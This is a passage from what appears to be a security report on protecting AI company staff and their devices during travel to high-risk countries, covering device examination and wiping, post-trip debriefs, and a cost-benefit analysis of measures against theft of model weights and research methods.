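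*ISM-1556*, as copied on ismcontrol.pages.dev, requires Australian government staff returning from high-risk or extreme-risk countries to reset the credentials they used with their devices and watch their accounts for signs of compromise, such as failed logins. After a traveller changes a password, an attempt to log in with the old one suggests that someone stole it. The returned laptop can cause the same failed logins if its mail app keeps trying the old password, so the laptop needs to stay off.

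### What an examination can find

Before anyone wipes a device, the security team has to decide whether to examine it, because wiping destroys the evidence. Examiners copy the storage and then work from the copy where they can.

Phone makers restrict access to much of the operating system, so examiners often rely on a backup and the phone's diagnostic logs. They search these for traces of known spyware, such as the names of its processes and the web addresses it contacts. Amnesty International's free Mobile Verification Toolkit automates much of this search. Examiners can also find unfamiliar apps, or a management profile that lets someone else control the phone's settings.

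Examiners can compare a laptop's current state with a record that IT staff made before departure. A useful record includes serial numbers, photographs of the inside, lists of programs, user accounts and trusted certificates, and hashes of the start-up files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Five days of normal use alter thousands of files, so examiners concentrate on those that should have stayed the same. They start the laptop from their own drive, because malware in the laptop's operating system can hide files from any program running on that system.

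Examiners can also read the laptop's main firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's version or a copy made before the trip. But the storage drive, the network card and often the keyboard have their own firmware, which few companies have the tools to check.

A check can find nothing on a device that was compromised. An intruder who only copied the drive may have left no trace. Some phone spyware runs only in memory and disappears when the phone restarts, and other malware deletes its own traces. A search for known spyware will also miss new tools, which an intelligence service might use against a particularly valuable target.

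A company should not put a laptop that officers took away back into use just because an examination found nothing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose officers compromise half of the laptops they take away, and an examination detects 40% of the compromised ones. Of 100 such laptops, 50 are compromised and the examiners identify 20. The other 80 look clean, but 30 of them, more than one in three, are compromised. An examination is worth paying for when the company needs to know what an attacker did, for example because the device held a sensitive file or more staff are about to make the same trip.

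### Wiping and destroying devices

The current US guidance on wiping storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It keeps three methods:

- Clear removes data from the storage that a user can normally reach, for example by overwriting it or doing a factory reset.
- Purge makes the data unrecoverable even with the best laboratory techniques, but leaves the device potentially reusable.
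- Destroy makes the data unrecoverable and the storage unusable.

*What NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changes for Device Sanitization*, a summary by the erasure software vendor Phonecheck, says that NIST prefers purging to clearing where possible. It also recommends a signed certificate for each device. NIST now refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for most technical instructions.

Overwriting is unreliable on the flash storage in modern laptops and phones because it can miss spare capacity that holds old data. In a July 2025 draft, NIST gave the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, only 900 of which the user can reach. An ordinary overwrite could miss data in the other 124.

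Cryptographic erase avoids this problem by deleting the encryption key, which typically takes a fraction of a second and leaves only scrambled data. It suits a loaner that IT staff encrypted before putting any files on it. The draft warns against relying on this method if sensitive data was on the device before encryption, or if backup copies of the key might survive. A company that keeps recovery keys for its laptops therefore also has to delete the one for that device.

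NIST wrote its guidance to keep stored data confidential, not to remove malware. Even a perfect purge of the drive doesn't erase a copy that an intruder made in Shanghai, and it can leave malicious firmware elsewhere in the laptop or a recording device under the keyboard. Before reusing a laptop, IT staff should therefore reinstall its firmware and operating system, using files from the manufacturer. This removes many kinds of malware, but not added hardware or malicious firmware in parts they can't update.

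Breaking a device doesn't reliably destroy its data. The draft cautions that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts readable in a laboratory, and it advises against shredding for anything but the least sensitive data. If the device still works, IT staff should first run a cryptographic erase, so that surviving fragments are scrambled, and then use a specialist firm to destroy it. Dropping a trip phone into an airport bin, as the US university UNCP advises, doesn't destroy the data on it.

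### Choosing what to do with each device

How to handle a device after the trip depends more on what happened to it than on which country it visited. The table assumes the traveler took a loaner device with a temporary account. The same rules apply when US border officers take a device.

| | Never out of sight | Left in a hotel room | Taken away by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to assume | An attack over the network is possible | Someone may have copied the drive or planted something | Officers have copied everything on it and may have altered it |
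| Accounts and passwords | Close the account and change all passwords on return | The same, and retire any security key left in the room | Close the account as soon as the traveller calls; retire any security key they held |
| Examination | Check the login records | Also check the seal, start-up files and main firmware; examine fully if anything looks wrong | Examine fully if the company needs to know what they did |
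| Laptop or phone | Purge, reinstall and reuse as a loaner | Purge, reinstall and reuse only for high-risk trips; destroy after signs of tampering | Keep as evidence if needed, then destroy, whatever the examination finds |

A device packed in checked luggage counts as one left in a hotel room. If officers looked through a phone by hand in front of its owner, the company can treat the phone as if it never left the owner's sight, once the owner has changed any password the officers saw. If the officers connected a cable to the phone, the company should treat it as if they had taken it away.

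The company can keep a laptop that is probably fine for high-risk trips, where the company already assumes that someone may compromise the device, rather than destroy it. That is reasonable after a night in a hotel room, but a laptop that officers have altered could expose the next traveller from the first day. Before anyone wipes or destroys a company-owned device, the company's lawyers should confirm that the company has no duty to preserve it.

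### The debrief and normal access

The debrief takes about 20 minutes, ideally on the first working day back, before the traveller forgets names and details. The interviewer asks:

- where each device was during the trip, and who handled it
- who showed unusual interest in the traveller's work, and what they asked
- whether the traveller said anything they now regret
- whether anyone offered money, gifts, a job or another invitation
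- whether officials contacted the traveller or any relatives

For a researcher with unpublished methods, a debrief about what they discussed on the trip may matter more than anything IT staff do to the laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe staff letting information slip in casual conversations, talks or social settings as a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. If the company knows what the researcher disclosed, it can warn colleagues, publish sooner or file a patent application.

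Comparing debriefs is also useful. One stranger's question about data cleaning means little, but if three travellers meet the same person at different conferences, that person is probably targeting the company's staff. Managers should not attend debriefs, so that travellers can speak freely. Everyone who visits the same destination should get the same questions, whatever their nationality. The interviewer should also ask travellers to report new messages from people they met, since a recruiter may wait months before following up.

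The administrator then restores the traveller's normal account on the laptop that stayed at home. This doesn't have to wait until the trip devices are examined, because the account was suspended and never used on them. The traveller should ask for the account to be restored in person when handing in the devices, not by email. The administrator issues new keys for code repositories and cloud servers instead of reactivating the old ones, and watches the account more closely for a month. If officials have threatened the traveller or a relative, the company should first agree with the traveller on which permissions to restore.

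### Common failures

Charging the trip phone from a work computer may undo all these precautions. The cable carries data as well as power, and a compromised phone can act as a keyboard and enter commands. Australia's *Guidelines for enterprise mobility* (2026) tell staff never to let untrusted people connect their devices, even to charge them. After the trip, travellers should treat their own phone with the same suspicion and charge it from a wall charger.

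Holiday photos are another common reason to reconnect a trip phone. An engineer who signs in to a personal cloud account to save them also puts a login for that account on the phone. The security team should offer to copy the pictures on an isolated computer and save them as new image files before returning them.

Some travellers change their passwords on the returned laptop, which exposes the new passwords to any attacker who has compromised it. Others only change the last digit, such as from 1 to 2, and an attacker with the old password will soon guess the new one. Loan devices sometimes go back into the cupboard unwiped, and the next traveller takes them to another country. This is less likely if each device has a numbered label that IT staff remove only after wiping the device.

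Personal phones are harder to handle because the company usually has no right to wipe them. If an employee took one on a family visit, the company should block it from work accounts until the owner has reset it. The owner should restore it from a backup made before the trip, since a later one could bring back a malicious app or setting. Many people won't have such a backup unless the company reminds them to make one before they leave.

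## What the protection costs and what it buys

Every protected trip uses up equipment, IT hours and some of the traveller's goodwill. No public source seems to give the full cost, so an employer has to estimate it from partial figures and compare it with what a theft might cost.

### Devices and staff time

Hardware is usually the smallest cost. Bassill, who writes a privacy guide for company directors, puts the price of a second-hand Chromebook for travel at £150 to £250. Stanford University's *Travel Loaner Program* lends kits free to staff visiting high-risk countries, though their departments pay for loss or damage. The university's *5 Facts About the New Travel Loaner Program* also lists a possible charge of $99 for each week a kit is late. IT staff must also prepare every kit, and their time costs more than the laptop.

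In a survey by COGR (2023), an association of US research universities, 75% of 197 respondents put IT among the three areas of research security that would need the most extra resources, and 43% included international travel. COGR also collected costs from ten universities that were adapting to new federal disclosure and research security rules. Six reported IT investments of roughly $25,000 to $500,000, and nine reported about 100 to 3,500 hours of preparation. Only part of this concerns travel, but setting up a programme can evidently cost far more than the devices.

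Loaner devices and suspended access would plausibly cost an AI company $2,000 per trip in total, under the following assumptions. A laptop, two phones and a security key cost $3,000 and last ten trips, which comes to $300 a trip. IT staff spend five hours on the devices and one on the accounts, which adds $600 at $100 an hour. The traveller spends two hours collecting and testing the devices and loses three and a half hours of work for lack of normal access, which adds $1,100 at $200 an hour.

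The lost work is the least certain part. Someone who would otherwise spend every evening in Shanghai supervising training runs might lose 20 hours, which raises the total to $5,300. Fixed programme costs of $200,000 a year would add $1,000 per trip at a company that makes 200 high-risk trips a year, and $10,000 per trip at a company that makes 20.

### Resentment, missed trips and workarounds

Staff dislike some measures more than others. TIGTA's *IRS Employees’ Unauthorized Use of Mobile Devices Overseas* (2026), from the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, explains that the agency came to lend phones for foreign travel because its executives found a loaner less annoying than having their own phones wiped when they got home.

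Other executives prefer not to visit Hong Kong because they would have to leave their usual phones and laptops at home, according to a Financial Times report cited in Armour Comms' *Should your staff use burner phones on business trips?* Armour Comms sells secure communications, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of burner phones, but the complaint is believable. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), a speaker from Columbia University said that every new piece of research security infrastructure causes friction, which may deter researchers from international collaborations. That is an administrator's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the researchers who turned down or left a job over a travel rule.

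Any estimate of what a refused trip costs is therefore even rougher. Suppose that missing a conference costs the company $20,000 in lost meetings, partnerships and conversations with possible recruits, and that the refusal raises the researcher's chance of resigning by three percentage points. If a replacement would cost $1 million, the higher chance of resignation adds an expected $30,000, for a total of $50,000. If a replacement would cost $10 million, the total is $320,000.

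Measures that make work too difficult can cost money and protect very little. FedScoop's *Secret Service put protectees, employees at risk with mobile device security blunders* describes an inspector general's audit of the agency that guards the US president. Agents routinely used personal phones, partly because their official ones kept dropping the VPN connection and couldn't download apps they needed. The agency also failed to consistently follow its policy of wiping phones after foreign missions. One employee said that nobody had wiped their phone in eight years and 20 foreign trips, some of them to high-risk countries. Another remembered about four wipes in 15 trips, so an estimate that assumed full compliance would overstate the policy's benefit for that employee about fourfold.

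### The break-even rule

Four quantities determine whether a measure is worth its cost. C is the cost of the measure per trip, and L is the average loss if an attacker succeeds. The chance of that happening on one unprotected trip is p, and r is the share of the expected loss that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. The measure saves rpL and costs C, so it pays if

p > C / (rL)

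If the $2,000 package of loaner devices and suspended access halves the expected loss (r = 0.5) and a successful attack costs $100 million, the package pays for itself when the chance of a successful attack is above 2,000 / (0.5 × 100,000,000), or 1 in 25,000 trips. For comparison, US border officers search the devices of about one traveller in 7,600.

Now assume that a travel ban costs $50,000 per trip and removes only 90% of the expected loss, because some staff will go anyway and tell nobody. Compared with no protection, the ban is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,800. But the company could already remove half the expected loss for $2,000, so the other $48,000 removes a further 40% of the original expected loss. That is worth the money only if the chance is above 48,000 / (0.4 × 100,000,000), or about 1 in 830.

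A company that skips this second step can choose the wrong measure. If the true chance is 1 in 1,200, the ban saves about $25,000 per trip after its own cost, but the cheaper package would save nearly $40,000.

### Which assumption decides the result

The size of the loss matters most. The table keeps the costs and the values of r as they were and changes only L.

| Loss from a successful attack | The $2,000 package pays above | The extra $48,000 for a ban pays above |
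|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 8 |
| $10 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 83 |
| $100 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 830 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 8,300 |

Changing r has a smaller effect. With L at $100 million, the package's threshold falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 40,000 as the share of the loss it removes rises from a tenth to eight tenths. The threshold above which the ban is worth its extra cost rises by the same factor, from about 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 210, because the package leaves less of the loss for the ban to remove.

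RAND does not price the theft of particular insights, and there is no standard figure for weights either. Training costs give a very rough idea of what weights are worth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that these costs grow 3.5 times a year. If the estimated $78 million for GPT-4 had grown at that rate for three years, a frontier training run would now cost about $3.3 billion. This is closer to what a thief saves than to what the developer loses, since the developer still has its copy of the weights. Most stolen logins won't lead to the weights. If one in 30 did, and the theft cost the developer $3 billion, the average loss per stolen login would be $100 million.

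The rule leaves out two things that favour more protection. It treats one loss of $100 million as no worse than 100 losses of $1 million, although the single loss could bankrupt a start-up. The rule also counts only the company's own losses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a concern among researchers that some insights could help non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. People outside the company would bear that harm, so a government would have reason to use a larger L than the company.

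### The engineer and the researcher

The rule gives quite different answers for two travellers, the engineer whose login gives access to the model weights and the researcher who knows unpublished methods. The table assumes a loss of $100 million for both, so they differ only in how much each measure helps. Loaner devices account for $1,200 of the $2,000 and suspended access for $800. Each row adds to the one above it, except that refusing the trip replaces both other measures.

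| Measure | Extra cost | Further share of loss removed, engineer | Pays above, engineer | Further share of loss removed, researcher | Pays above, researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending access | $800 | 0.7 | 1 in 87,500 | 0.1 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Adding loaner devices | $1,200 | 0.1 | 1 in 8,300 | 0.1 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Refusing the trip | $48,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 210 | 0.7 | 1 in 1,500 |

Suspending the engineer's access provides most of the protection. Under RAND's WSL2 rule, the weights stay on the company's servers, so the engineer's normal laptop doesn't contain them, and a loaner mainly protects old files and saved logins. Once the company has suspended access, refusing the trip adds little protection.

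Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. Suspending the engineer's access therefore protects a few of the researcher's secrets too.

Neither of the cheap measures protects what the researcher remembers, so refusing the researcher's trip is worth the cost at about a seventh of the risk that would justify refusing the engineer's. A briefing reduces the same exposure at lower cost. If it takes an hour each from the researcher and a security specialist, it costs $300. If it removes a tenth of the expected loss, it is worth that cost when the risk is above 1 in 33,000.

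In practice L will differ too, because a thief can use a stolen method repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. A thief who stole its core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used them to make every later model more useful.

A method's value also depends on who steals it, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for a design called mixture of experts, which might improve efficiency by 1.1 times in a modest run and four times in one 100,000 times larger. A rival developer with a big data centre would gain far more from using such a method than a small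 start-up would, though the start-up could sell it to the developer.

### How quickly an insight loses value

A ban on a researcher's travel makes sense only while the secret method they know is worth stealing. RAND puts the halving time for the required computing power at eight months, which gives a first estimate of how long the method stays valuable. If it halves the computing power a training run needs, rivals who improve at the average rate will reach the same efficiency by other means in about eight months. By the same arithmetic, a method that saves 30% gives a lead of about four months, and one that saves 90% about 27 months.

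A method can stay useful for much longer than the lead it provides. A rival that has caught up by other means can still add the stolen method to its own methods. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the transformer was worth almost two years of average progress. Developers still build on the transformer nine years after its introduction.

There are several newer estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running open models at a given level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that models can complete, which also captures improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates, which range from 1.1× to 300× per year, and gives its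 author's best guess. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly it gets cheaper to match a capability that another model already has. That is close to the situation of a would-be thief deciding whether to steal a method or wait.

| Source | Improvement per year | Time for the required computing power to halve |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's figure, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
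| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (likely range 2 to 50) | 3.6 months (12 to 2) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months |

The first three agree closely, but they may share the same weaknesses. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a problem in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that supplied RAND's figure. If developers with better methods also choose different amounts of computing power, the study can't cleanly separate the effect of the methods from that of the computing power. Epoch AI concedes that this could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggests that much of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than a steady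 supply of new ideas. If so, rivals who wait may not find a substitute for a particular method as fast as the table implies.

Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

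A faster pace would normally make secrets go stale sooner, but the OpenAI data can also support the opposite view. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the jump came largely from two years of research reaching OpenAI's models at once, after a long failure to scale up pretraining. If so, some of those methods were still valuable up to two years after researchers found them.

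For a travel policy, reviewing decisions regularly matters more than knowing exactly how fast a method loses value. If stealing the researcher's method would cost the company $100 million today, refusing a trip is worthwhile when the chance that it leads to the theft is above about 1 in 1,500. If the method's value halves every eight months, that threshold rises to about 1 in 730 after eight months. Using Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of decline, it rises to about 1 in 310. A refusal should therefore expire, perhaps after three months. Postponing a family visit until the company has published the method may be much less of a hardship for the researcher than refusing it, and may protect the company just as well.

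### The case for spending less

Attackers often don't need to wait for anyone to travel. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, and software from outside suppliers. RAND also cites a finding that about 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code, contain an unprotected secret such as a password or key. A company that has never searched its code for such secrets would probably gain more from doing that than from buying loaner laptops.

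The public record of thefts from travellers is also thin. The best-documented case, Xu Yanjun's, concerned aircraft engines, and no AI developer appears in the public record to have lost weights or methods through a traveller's device. An employee who wants to sell a training method can copy it at the office. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks to insights. Their view deserves weight, but it is a judgement rather than a count of incidents, and only three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks.

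Part of the reply is that companies would rarely know about a theft. Copying a drive leaves much less evidence than using a phone abroad, which shows up on the bill, and the US tax agency couldn't reliably detect even that. It told its inspector general, TIGTA, that its systems had raised 103 alerts about devices overseas in fiscal year 2024 and that only one was unauthorised. TIGTA then compared the phone company's monthly reports with travel records and found 173 unauthorised connections, by 121 employees in 37 countries. The agency already received those reports but used them only to check the charges.

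Even if a company detected every loss, its record might not show whether protection is worth buying, because the break-even chances are so small. When something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. A company with 1,000 trips and no losses can therefore conclude only that the chance is below about 1 in 330, and a chance that high would still justify the ban in the first example. To show that the $2,000 package isn't worth buying, the company would need about 75,000 trips without a loss, or 750,000 if it noticed only one loss in ten. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against cheap measures, but it doesn't show that attacks are common.

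Another reply is that a small theft can lead to a large one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that real attackers usually chain several techniques, and that using one foothold to gain further access was central to the breach of the password manager LastPass. A traveller's login may be worth little to an attacker until it helps them impersonate the traveller to an administrator. Some travel measures also make remote attacks harder. A hardware security key works just as well against a fake login page sent from another continent.

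Remote attacks do weaken the case for travel measures. Suppose that half the attackers whom the package stops in Shanghai later get the same thing over the internet. The package then removes a quarter of the expected loss instead of half, and is worth its cost if the risk from a trip is above 1 in 12,500, which is still a low threshold. The same adjustment raises the threshold for the ban from about 1 in 830 to 1 in 420, and few employers could claim with any confidence that their trips are that dangerous. The sceptics are right about bans for most staff, and that a company should fix its security at home first. They are probably wrong about suspending access, which costs too little for their objections to matter much.

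### Why RAND's experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in the two lowest levels of protection, on the importance of personnel security, and on dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and rooms that block radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

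They argued most about measures that reduce productivity and collaboration or change a company's culture. Both sides generally agreed that protection was needed and that these measures had drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the need justified the drawbacks in a particular company.

The break-even rule helps explain how that can happen. Two experts can accept the same C and the same r but reach opposite conclusions because one thinks a theft would cost $10 million and the other $1 billion. In the general example, refusing a trip is worth the cost only if the chance of theft is above 1 in 83 at the first figure, or 1 in 8,300 at the second. To resolve this, the company has to decide what its secrets are worth rather than argue more about locks or travel forms. RAND leaves that decision to the company.

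Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings and staff vetting for the top levels can take years to put in place. A company may therefore have good reason to start on them before it can show that they are worth the money. It has little reason to adopt the strictest travel rules early, because it can tighten them in a week and relax them just as fast.

### Measures ranked by value for money

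This ranking is for someone with sensitive access who is visiting a high-risk country. It starts with the measures that are worth taking even at the lowest level of risk.

1. **Switching devices off and keeping them at hand.** This costs a few minutes a day and some inconvenience at dinner.
2. **Suspending access before departure.** An administrator needs about an hour, and the traveller loses some work. It protects the engineer most.
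3. **Closing the temporary account and changing passwords on return.** This takes an hour or two and limits the damage from a theft that nobody noticed.
4. **A briefing before the trip and a debrief afterwards.** These are among the few measures that help protect what a researcher remembers. They are easy to neglect. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Process to Monitor and Mitigate International Travel* (2026) found that the US central bank's board had no formal programme to prepare staff for travel risks, although they had taken thousands of foreign trips with its devices in two years.
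5. **Loaner devices.** They cost more than the measures above and achieve much less if the normal login still works. They need to be good enough that travellers don't switch to their own phones.
6. **Privacy screens and tamper seals.** Both are very cheap, but each deals with a small part of the risk.
7. **Postponing the trip or sending a colleague.** This can protect a method almost as well as a refusal, with less resentment.
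8. **A full examination of returned devices.** It takes days of a specialist's time and can miss a careful attacker, so it is worth buying only after something suspicious has happened.
9. **Refusing the trip.** This is poor value for the engineer once access is off. For a researcher whose method would be very costly to lose, it can be worth more than everything from loaners down.

For the researcher, the briefing moves up to second, ahead of suspending access. Postponing the trip moves ahead of loaner devices if the method will soon be public, since waiting a few weeks may then be less of a burden than preparing the devices.
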